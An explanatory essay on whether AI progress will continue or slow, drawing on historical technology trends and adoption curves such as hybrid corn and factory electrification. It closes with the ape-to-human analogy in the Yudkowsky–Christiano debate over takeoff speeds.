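Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion, with 104 billion on each of its two pieces of silicon. The number on a single piece therefore doubled every 2.1 years on average over 53 years, close to the two-year doubling that Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1975. In the data collected for *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), the cost of a transistor fell by an average of about 39 per cent a year over 38 years, and the cost of hard disk storage by about 44 per cent a year over 20 years. Computing power per dollar has grown for six decades at the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, 1.5-fold a year, which compounds to a factor of more than 30 billion.

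Part of the reason is that, for decades, smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper and used less power, so a single line of research improved almost everything that buyers cared about. When one way of shrinking transistors ran into problems, engineers found others, including new insulating materials, transistors that stand up from the chip like fins, and printing with extreme ultraviolet light. The other part is that cheaper chips created new markets, from personal computers to phones and data centres, and the revenue paid for the next, more expensive factory.

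Foster's distinction between time and effort matters here. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Density still grew exponentially over time because effort kept growing. If the market for chips had stopped expanding in 1990, progress might have followed an S-curve.

Processor clock speeds rose from under one megahertz in 1971 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, but they haven't doubled since, because smaller transistors stopped using proportionately less power and faster chips would have overheated. Manufacturers instead put more processing units on each chip, which helps only with work that a programmer can divide into parallel parts. Neural networks suit this kind of chip very well.

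### What larger samples show

Writers choose airspeed and transistors as examples because they are striking, so neither shows how performance usually grows. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, Sood and Tellis (2005) examined 14 technologies in four markets and found that a single S-curve described them poorly. Performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then improve sharply, in steps. The performance paths of competing technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never crossed, whereas S-curve theory predicted that a new technology would start below the old one, cross it once and end above it. With two colleagues, Sood and Tellis later built a forecasting model called Step And Wait on the pattern of flat periods and sharp steps, and compared it with eight other models in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012).

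These results weaken S-curve arguments on both sides. If flat stretches regularly come before jumps, a flat stretch is poor evidence that a technology has reached its ceiling. But the jumps follow no fixed timetable, so people who expect continued growth can't count on the next one coming in time to keep performance on trend.

Two larger studies looked at costs instead of performance, and there the picture is smoother. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, took 62 technologies, from aluminium to beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data each. For every possible starting date they fitted several formulas to the earlier data, forecast the later costs and measured the errors. The two most successful were these:

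**Moore's law: cost = B·e^(−mt)**

**Wright's law: cost = B·x^(−w)**

Here t is time, x is the number of units produced so far, and B, m and w are constants that differ between technologies. In this general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a constant percentage every year. In Wright's law, they fall by a constant percentage each time total production doubles, perhaps because people learn by making things.

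Wright's law forecast best, but only by a small margin. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found a slight advantage for Wright's law, and found that it and Moore's law usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. The two laws give similar forecasts because if total production x grows exponentially at rate g, then x is proportional to e^(gt), and Wright's law turns into Moore's law with m = wg. Production grew roughly exponentially in nearly all 62 cases.

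Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts only when production stops growing at a steady rate, and Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to compare the two. The data on AI have the same limitation, because spending, computing power and capability have all risen together. We therefore can't tell from them whether, if investment levelled off, AI would keep improving at the same rate, as Moore's law predicts, or slow down, as Wright's law predicts.

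Farmer and Lafond asked how far a forecaster should trust a constant rate. They treated each technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed average amount each year plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. They then made 6,391 forecasts of costs that were already on record, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only six years of data for each. If shocks in different years are independent, the expected squared error is

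**(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)**

where m is now the number of past yearly changes in the data and τ is the number of years ahead. The units are the technology's own year-to-year variance. The term τ reflects the shocks still to come, and τ²/m reflects error in the estimated trend, which grows faster as the forecast reaches further ahead. With five past changes, the typical error is about 1.5 times an ordinary yearly fluctuation after one year and 7.7 times after ten. Actual squared errors were about twice what the formula gives, because unusually good or bad years tended to cluster. After a correction for this, the model described the errors well.

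Progress kept roughly to its trend for up to 11 years and was slightly slower than forecast beyond that. Forecasts also improved when they used more past data, which suggests that the underlying rates were fairly stable. Even so, the uncertainty becomes large. Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the full method implies a median price of about 15 cents in 2030. The range within one standard deviation is about 5 to 42 cents, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the price will be higher than in 2013. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable, so a forecast for AI should probably have a wider margin of error than one for solar panels.

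This is the best evidence that extrapolating a constant rate works, but it is biased towards continuity in two ways. First, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept only the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement over the whole period. That excluded nuclear power, for instance, whose cost rose. Someone forecasting from the early years of a trend doesn't know whether the technology will pass that test. Second, the studies measure the cost of a standard unit, which can keep falling after peak performance stalls. Planes, for example, can get cheaper without getting faster. The studies are therefore a better guide to the price of existing AI capabilities than to how capable the best system will be.

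### Sudden jumps

A trend can also jump ahead of its past rate. AI Impacts looked for such jumps in 38 trends from 21 areas of technology, and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it would have made 100 years' progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

They found ten events that clearly put some trend more than a century ahead. One was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. Other events included the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the Pyramid of Djoser. At least one such jump occurred in 32 per cent of the trends, and these jumps accounted for an average of 14 per cent of a trend's total progress.

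The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper bound for other technologies. Two of the trends concerned AI. The ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contained no jump of ten years or more. Neither did the error rates of image recognition systems, even in 2012, when AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous, won the main contest. But the image record covered only two earlier years of the contest, which is very little data for establishing a trend.

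Changes in the rate of progress may be more informative than the jumps. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15, a sharp change coincided with a jump. For superconductors, the record temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 breakthrough and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress for some time, not just a return to the old rate from a higher starting point.

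The size of a jump also depends on the curve that a researcher assumes. The largest warships of the British navy grew hyperbolically until the 1860s. Their tonnage shows eleven jumps of more than ten years of progress when measured against exponential growth, but none when measured against a hyperbola. The hyperbola reaches infinite ship size in the late 1860s. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship that weighed about five times as much as any before it, appeared about a decade earlier. It lost money for years, and some forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

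### What could extend or end the AI trend

In computing, new S-curves kept following old ones for half a century, but in airspeed they did not. History therefore supports no general rule that another S-curve will come or that the current one is ending, and either claim about AI needs a reason specific to AI. Developers have recently had three main ways to turn computing power into capability, and the case for a slowdown differs between them.

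*Pretraining* teaches a model to predict large amounts of text and other data. Its most obvious limit is the supply of data. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI projected that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Genewein and colleagues point out that a shortage of text need not stop progress, because models may be able to learn from data they generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of its lead developers, credited better pretraining for part of a gain as large as any his team had seen. He had an interest in saying so, but his account is some evidence against the view that returns from pretraining had already collapsed.

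*Reasoning training* rewards a model for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI introduced it publicly in September 2024 with its o1 model, whose accuracy on competition mathematics rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used. The case for expecting a slowdown is stronger here. Reasoning training began as a small part of the total cost, so developers could increase it tenfold within months. Once it takes up a large share of their computing power, it can grow only as fast as the total. In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI argued that this could happen within about a year. Reasoning training also seems to be an inefficient way to improve performance. Ord estimated from the published charts in 2025 that matching the gain from letting a model think 100 times longer takes 10,000 times more reasoning training. Companies seldom reveal how they divide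 computing power between stages, so outsiders can't easily tell how much room remains to increase reasoning training's share.

*Inference compute* is the computing power that a finished model uses on each task. Running a model for longer on a task also brings gains roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power, and customers pay for that computing power every time. But prices are falling. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5-fold to 10-fold a year since 2023, and another that it has fallen 13-fold a year on average. This is good evidence that more people will be able to afford long runs, but it doesn't show that much longer runs will keep solving harder problems.

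AI progress also resembles computing more than airspeed in the number of improvements behind it. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in algorithmic efficiency mostly to many small improvements, with only a few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A trend like this can continue if any one improvement fails, whereas airspeed depended on three or four generations of engine, and its trend ended when one had no successor.

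The economic cause that stopped the airspeed record from rising could still slow AI. Genewein and colleagues' estimates imply that effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, instead of about 11-fold, if only investment stopped growing. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, progress would then continue at about 62 per cent of its former speed. It would slow further if finding better algorithms requires ever larger experiments.

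Someone who trusts none of these mechanisms can use Lindy's rule, which gives a trend that has lasted t years a probability of s/(t + s) of ending within the next s years. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* dates the current era of AI from 2019 and so gives the trend a 22 per cent chance of ending within two years. The result depends heavily on the trend chosen. The chance is 50 per cent for reasoning training, which has been public for about two years, but only 3 per cent for the growth of computing power per dollar, which has lasted sixty years.

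## How technologies spread through an economy

Airspeed records and transistor counts describe the best machines engineers could build, not the ones most people used. Adoption follows a separate curve, which starts later. The ceiling on adoption is easier to estimate than the ceiling on capability because forecasters can count the possible users. They also have good records of how earlier inventions spread, which partly explain why some took a few years and others took decades.

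### Imitation and a finite population

People adopt a new product partly because they hear about it from the seller or the press, and partly because they see others using it. Vitanov and Ausloos (2012), in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion*, list one model for mass media, one for word of mouth and a mixed model that combines them. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the best-known mixed model in 1969:

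**dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)**

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and 1 − F is the share who have not. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the yearly rate at which people adopt without the influence of earlier adopters. The coefficient of imitation, q, determines how much the rate rises above p as the product spreads.

Suppose that 1,000 firms will eventually adopt a product, with p at 0.01 and q at 0.4. At first there are no adopters to imitate, and firms adopt at a rate of 10 a year. Once 100 firms have the product, each of the others adopts at a rate of 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 5 per cent a year, so the remaining 900 adopt at 45 a year. Adoption peaks after nine years at 105 firms a year, when just under half have adopted. When 900 firms have the product, each of the others adopts at a rate of 37 per cent a year, but only 100 are left, so the total falls to 37 a year.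 Adoption speeds up as more firms imitate earlier adopters, then slows as fewer firms are left to adopt.

Without imitation (q = 0) there is no S-curve, because adoption is fastest on the first day and slows from then on. A higher p also shortens the slow start. In the example, raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 moves the peak from nine years to under three. Adding an AI assistant to a program that millions of people already have has a similar effect.

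The Bass model counts someone who tries a product once the same as someone who uses it all day. It also takes the number of eventual adopters as given, though that number is hard to estimate from early sales. The model does not explain why p and q differ between products, or why the same product spreads quickly in one place and slowly in another.

### Hybrid corn

In the 1930s American farmers began to plant hybrid corn, which yielded 15 to 20 per cent more than the older varieties. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, took official estimates of the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed each year and fitted a logistic curve for each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts. This reduced each area's history to a start date, a speed and a ceiling. He defined the start as the date when hybrids reached a tenth of their ceiling. These are the results for five states, with his speeds converted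 into years:

| State | Start | Years from 10 to 90 per cent of ceiling | Ceiling (share of corn acreage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 9.8 | 94% |
| Texas | 1944 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 8.8 | 80% |

Profit explained much of the variation in all three numbers. A hybrid that suits Iowa may fail in Georgia, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region. Seed companies started where they expected to sell the most, so commercial development began in the Corn Belt, although the key invention came from Connecticut. Georgia's farmers started late mainly because nobody offered them a good hybrid before the mid-1940s. Hybrids also reached the north sooner than expected from the size of its corn crop, because the public experiment stations of Minnesota and Wisconsin started breeding early.

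Farmers adopted hybrid corn faster where they stood to gain more from it. The same percentage improvement meant more bushels per acre where yields were already high, and more money on farms that grew more corn. Average yields before hybrids and corn acres per farm together explained about two thirds of the variation in adoption speed between states. A large gain is also easier to notice. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) adds that almost no farmers switched all their corn to hybrids the first time they tried them.

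The same two measures explained about 70 per cent of the variation in ceilings between states. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, hybrids levelled off at 30 to 60 per cent of the acreage because they weren't profitable on the poorer land.

The study has some weaknesses. Officials had instructions to smooth doubtful figures with a growth curve, which may have improved the logistic's fit, although Griliches read their correspondence and thought the effect was small. Poor corn land and poor farmers also tended to go together, so it is hard to tell whether low profits or poverty slowed adoption. Griliches also revised some of his ceilings. In 1957 he put Louisiana's at 53 per cent and those of Mississippi and South Carolina at 60, but three years later he expected the South to settle at 70 to 80 per cent.

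Hybrid corn is still good evidence that the speed of adoption isn't fixed by the technology or by the people who adopt it. Edwin Mansfield found a similar pattern in industry, where the spread of inventions such as the diesel locomotive depended on how profitable they were and how much initial investment they required. If AI systems become more useful or cheaper, their adoption curve should get steeper and level off at a higher point.

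### Factory electrification and adoption lags between countries

Farmers could switch to hybrid corn by buying different seed, but factory owners had to change much more to get the full benefit of electricity. The economic historian Paul David describes the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. By the early 1920s they supplied slightly more than half, and manufacturing productivity surged only then. If adoption followed a logistic curve through those two points, going from 10 to 90 per cent would take about thirty years.

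In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a system of shafts and belts, and machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, and their savings were modest. Giving each machine its own motor brought larger gains, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings and stop one without stopping the rest. But the new layout required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still worked.

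David used this history to suggest that computers had done so little for measured productivity by 1990 because firms needed time to reorganise around them. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, which fits his explanation, though one later success isn't enough to conclude that every general-purpose technology will follow the same timetable.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied delays in the adoption of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimate that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and that they adopted newer technologies sooner after invention. In later work with 25 technologies, Comin and Martí Mestieri put the average lag at about 120 years for steam and motor ships and 7 years for the internet.

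These figures are easy to misuse in forecasts about AI because they measure how long a technology took to arrive in a country, averaged over rich and poor countries, and not how long it then took to spread. AI has already passed most of the arrival stage, since anyone with an internet connection in most of the world could use ChatGPT within months of its launch. The remaining delay is in how intensively people use it. Comin and Mestieri also found that arrival lags in rich and poor countries converged, while their intensity of use diverged.

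### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't imply that the effects will be small. They argue that AI methods, the applications companies build with them, and the adoption of those applications each move at their own speed.

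In slides with the same title, Narayanan further divides adoption into early use and adaptation. For example, large language models are a method, and a code editor that uses one is an application. Early use begins when individuals build simple apps with the editor. Adaptation would come later, if software became so cheap to write that everyone had programs made for their own needs.

Each stage can delay the next. A model may be too unreliable to build a product on, and people need time to learn to use a new product well. Organisations and laws may take longer still to change, because many people have to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They add that AI often speeds up parts of a job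 that earlier software had already made fast, so the real bottleneck remains.

In the follow-up, they also say that their forecast doesn't depend on capability reaching a plateau. They expect slow effects even if capability keeps improving rapidly, so they don't count a disappointing model as evidence for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it. To illustrate that forecasting capability is different from forecasting social effects, they cite a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research soon leads to superhuman AI. They say his predictions about the technology were strikingly accurate, but those about its social effects were mostly in the wrong direction.

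In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed their disagreement with the *AI 2027* team in a joint statement in *Asterisk* magazine. Both groups agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong artificial general intelligence arrives, and that such a system would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon.

The distinction between the stages is sound, but it doesn't imply that AI's effects will take decades. That estimate rests on precedents, which vary widely. Hybrid corn took four years to spread in Iowa, while electric motors took about thirty to spread through factories. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter is roughly like the corn farmer, who could try a little at low risk without changing anything else. A hospital that wants to reorganise its work around AI is more like the factory owner.

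### How fast AI is spreading

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about use in producing goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in autumn 2025. The Bureau then began to ask about use in any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping, and the share jumped to about 18 per cent. The jump comes mostly from the new wording, so joining the two series gives a false impression of a surge in use.

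If every firm eventually adopts AI, the old series' rise from 3.7 to 10 per cent in two years implies that going from 10 to 90 per cent would take about eight and a half years. That is about as fast as hybrid corn spread in Georgia, and more than three times as fast as electric motors. But a firm counts as an adopter if a single employee uses AI for a minor task, whereas David's figures measure how much of a factory's power came from electricity.

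The share of working time is a closer equivalent. According to surveys by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, American workers used generative AI for 4.1 per cent of their working hours in November 2024 and 5.7 per cent in August 2025. If that rise follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, the share would take nine or ten years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, so the two measures give similar speeds. The level is still low. If AI saved a quarter of the time in each hour of use, using it for 5.7 per cent of hours would save only 1.4 per cent of all working time.

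Bick and colleagues also compared AI with earlier technologies. By August 2025, almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT, about 55 per cent of American adults under 65 used generative AI. About 20 per cent used a personal computer three years after the IBM PC went on sale in 1981, and about 30 per cent used the internet three years after it opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history, and notes that adoption has been getting faster in general.

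One reason for the difference is that a new user of AI needs no new equipment. In the 1980s a personal computer cost thousands of dollars, whereas ChatGPT is free and runs on phones people already own. The comparison also depends on the start date chosen for each technology. Hobbyists could buy personal computers in 1975, and the transformer dates from 2017.

The most popular evidence for rapid adoption is a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and with services that were invitation-only at first or required a subscription. Other apps have grown as fast, including Threads, which then disappointed. They add that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply once curious early users had tried it, and that it seems to have taken another year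 to reach 200 million.

That slowdown didn't last. OpenAI reported 200 million weekly users in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025, doubling twice in fourteen months. It reported 900 million in February 2026, so growth had fallen from about 50 million users a month to about 25 million. This second slowdown may be the inflection point, but a forecaster who had said the same of the first would have been badly wrong.

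Narayanan and Kapoor argue that how much people use AI, and for what, is a better measure of diffusion than access. In 2024, most American doctors in one survey said they used AI, but many used it for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent used it to help with diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier.

Another of their examples is evidence of both slow and fast adoption. They report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on a given day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave that figure for free users only, and put it at 7 per cent for Plus subscribers. GPT-5 then began to choose the model automatically, and within days the shares rose to 7 per cent of free users and 24 per cent of Plus subscribers. People had been slow to learn about a useful feature, and a change to the product overcame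 much of that delay almost at once, but a product change could not rewrite medical liability law or redesign a hospital.

### Can slow adoption slow the technology itself?

In the recursive self-improvement loop, AI laboratories use their own models to develop better ones. A laboratory can use a new model in its research before anyone outside has seen it. Its staff know the tool well, gain much from faster research, and need far fewer outside permissions than a hospital does. Griliches found that hybrid corn arrived first and spread fastest where it was most profitable. By the same reasoning, AI laboratories should adopt AI earlier and faster than almost anyone else.

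Genewein and colleagues think part of the loop in which AI improves AI is probably already running, because models now help create and select the training data for their successors. This doesn't depend on adoption by the wider economy, so slow diffusion could delay AI's economic effects for years while capability kept accelerating. The post *ai is not normal technology* makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor: AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that doesn't show AI will remain like earlier technologies.

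Some critics of the explosion argument accept that capability and adoption can advance at different speeds. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes the trading firm Citadel Securities, which complains that commentators assume a self-improving AI will transform the economy as quickly as it improves. This is a fair objection to forecasts of explosive economic growth, but it does not settle how fast capability will improve inside the laboratories.

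Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that the loop can run on its own for long. They argue that some obstacles to building powerful AI, as well as to deploying it, lie outside the system, so a better technical design can't remove them. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that achieving recursive self-improvement would make this more likely. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the same issue of whether researchers could develop artificial general intelligence without leaving the laboratory.

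Improving AI models might require data from outside the laboratory. Models can practise mathematics and coding in a laboratory, but nobody can check there whether a model has managed a factory well or treated a patient correctly over several years. Learning those skills may require records that exist only once factories and hospitals use AI, in which case slow adoption would also slow improvements in capability. This limit would affect some skills far more than others. It is probably weakest for writing code and running experiments on computers, which make up much of AI research.

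Laboratories also rely on the wider economy for chips, electricity and money. Experiments need computing power, and its supply may limit self-improvement however clever the AI researchers become. Investors pay for that computing power because they expect customers to pay for AI later. So far, enough customers have paid to keep investment growing. Epoch AI reports that the combined annualised revenue of the major AI companies grew more than tenfold in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. If adoption fell short of investors' expectations, they could cut spending, leaving laboratories with less computing power for research.

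All of these limits take time to have an effect. A laboratory already owns or rents enough chips for months of experiments, and it can move computing power from customers to research if it is willing to lose the revenue. Slow adoption therefore couldn't do much to stop an acceleration that took only a few months, but one that took several years would need new chip factories, new power stations and customers to pay for them.

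## The step from apes to humans as a model for AI

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about seven million years ago, and the time since then is a little over 1 per cent of the time since the Cambrian explosion. In that period humans have built cities and spacecraft, while chimpanzees still use only simple tools, such as stones for cracking nuts. People who expect AI progress to accelerate too fast for slow adoption to restrain it often cite this as evidence that intelligence can increase suddenly.

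### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the fullest version of this analogy in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky points out that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet humans can do vastly more. Evolution had a few hundred thousand generations to produce the difference, and it works clumsily, through random mutations that tend to spread only if they help straight away.

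If each improvement to the brain had been much harder to reach than the last, later improvements should have taken much longer. Yudkowsky sees no sign of that, since the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained upright ape, to *Homo erectus*.

He finds further support in the brain's energy use, about 20 per cent of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19 per cent, and extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that used less energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better brain design must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Something similar happens when lamps become more efficient and people spend more on lighting, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

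Yudkowsky argues that natural selection improved brains from outside, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would use each gain in intelligence to find the next. If steady pressure from natural selection produced steady or even accelerating gains, he reasons, pressure that grows with intelligence should produce an explosion.

People who cite this argument often conflate two claims. One is that a small change in a mind's design can suddenly make it much more capable. The other is that intelligence doesn't become much harder to improve as it approaches the human level, which could make an intelligence explosion possible even without sudden leaps. Human evolution is relevant to both claims, but it includes no example of the feedback that would drive an explosion, because no human ancestor redesigned its own brain.

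The popular form of the argument rests on brain size, because AI developers can simply buy a fourfold increase in computing power. Yudkowsky thinks we can learn very little from size. Organs can grow quickly under strong selection, so if a larger ape brain had been enough, humans would probably have evolved much faster. He attributes most of the difference between apes and humans to better algorithms, meaning better ways for the brain to process information.

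He also uses population genetics to argue that improvements must have remained beneficial. If a mutation raises its carriers' fitness, roughly their expected number of offspring, by a fraction s, its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2s. In a population of N, this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With an advantage of 3 per cent and 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is 875 generations. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance would fall to 0.06 per cent and the time would rise to 87,500 generations, or about two million years, so brain evolution would almost have stopped.

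This calculation sets a minimum for the reproductive benefit of a better brain, but that benefit can overstate the gain in problem-solving ability, which is what matters to the argument. Where people compete for mates, someone slightly cleverer than a rival can have many more children without being able to solve any new problems. Yudkowsky concedes that such competition would weaken the inference to an AI working on an engineering problem, where being slightly better brings no disproportionate reward.

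### Brain growth, neuron counts and tests on apes

Skulls preserve a fairly good record of brain size. These are rough typical volumes:

| Species | When it lived | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.2 million years ago | 450 cm³ |
| Early *Homo erectus* | 1.8 million years ago | 800 cm³ |
| Late *Homo erectus* | 0.5 million years ago | 1,050 cm³ |
| Modern humans | Today | 1,350 cm³ |
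| Chimpanzees | Today | 390 cm³ |

Brain volume tripled in about three million years, doubling about every two million years and growing by less than a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation. In 2018 Andrew Du and colleagues analysed 94 fossil specimens and found that the overall trend was consistent with a gradual increase. By comparison, Genewein and colleagues' estimates imply that the computing power going into AI grows nearly fourfold a year, so it triples in about ten months.

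Human achievement grew rapidly without a matching increase in brain size. Brains reached roughly their modern volume at least 200,000 years ago, but people began to farm only about 12,000 years ago and to write about 5,000 years ago.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates the number of neurons in a brain by dissolving it into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in samples. In 2009 she and her colleagues estimated that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to what they would expect for a primate brain of that size. Chimpanzees have an estimated 28 billion and rhesus monkeys about 6 billion. Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, observes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

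That pattern could mean that growth brings ordinary gains until it crosses a threshold, or that something other than the number of neurons made the difference. Total counts are a crude guide, because African elephants have three times as many neurons as humans, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement.

Behavioural tests help to identify what changed. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. In the physical tasks they had to find hidden rewards, compare quantities or choose the right tool. In the social tasks they had to copy a solution, follow someone's gaze or work out what someone was trying to do. The average scores were:

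| Group | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

These results count against the idea that humans start life with a much better all-purpose intelligence. But the experimenters were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage in the social tasks, and many of the apes were much older than the children. Children later pull ahead on physical tasks too, after years of language and teaching. The human advantage seems to begin with learning from other people, though it may extend to other abilities.

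### What natural selection rewarded

In *Takeoff speeds*, an influential reply to Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) expects AI progress to be gradual. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already transform the world. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, since they are in many ways a slightly worse version of humans but have not transformed the world.

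Christiano answers that natural selection favored whatever helped chimpanzees leave offspring in their environment, where technology, science and the ability to build up culture made little difference. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology might therefore have been possible long before they spread. Once those abilities began to affect reproduction, they could improve rapidly, because all the easy gains were still available. But AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so he expects them to make the easy gains as they go.

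Alexander says that, on this view, evolution resembles a company that designs ever better products but has no sales department. When the chief executive opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because the company had neglected an obvious step for years.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that natural selection favoured human ancestors for chipping stone tools and outwitting each other, not for building nuclear power stations, yet the resulting brain was general enough to design one. So some fairly small set of changes to an ape's brain must give ability in many fields at once, whatever made those changes spread. In his reply, Christiano disputed only whether AI developers would come upon such changes suddenly.

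The gradual side of this debate still expects very rapid change. Christiano forecasts that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. A doubling now takes about 25 years. According to Alexander, Christiano also puts the chance of a sudden takeoff at about one in three.

Alexander illustrates the sudden version with a deliberately forced comparison. If 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to the history of AI since the mid-1950s, the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees correspond to about one year. The two histories need not run at proportional speeds, and Alexander was persuaded that the chimpanzee example is weak evidence.

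### Would simple changes give apes a culture?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo draws two questions from Christiano's reply. The first, which biology might help to answer, is whether simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. Ngo put the chance of this at 50 per cent. The second is whether developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their AI systems, which he put at 30 per cent. Christiano's reply seems to depend on both being true, and the probability of that would be only 15 per cent if the two were independent. Ngo calls his figures very rough and says the exercise moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

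A positive answer to the question about chimpanzees would support both sides. It would suggest that evolution missed an easy gain for millions of years, as Christiano supposes, and that a small change to a mind can have enormous consequences, as Yudkowsky supposes.

Ngo then considers why apes lack advanced culture. He gives 45 per cent to the explanation that natural selection did not directly reward the necessary skills. Language is useless without a listener, and listeners have to worry about being lied to. But chimpanzees help each other, and altruism can begin among relatives and spread, so it isn't obvious why these obstacles would have blocked culture.

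He gives another 40 per cent to the explanation that culture isn't very useful until a species is clever or sociable enough. For example, if each learner has a probability p of copying a skill correctly, a chain of learners has an average length of 1/(1 − p). That is ten when p is 90 per cent, twenty when it is 95 per cent and a hundred when it is 99 per cent. A steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture take off quite abruptly. He gives the last 15 per cent to the possibility that language and teaching are too complex for a species without other advanced mental skills. If either explanation is right, AI might also gain new abilities suddenly once it had the prerequisites.

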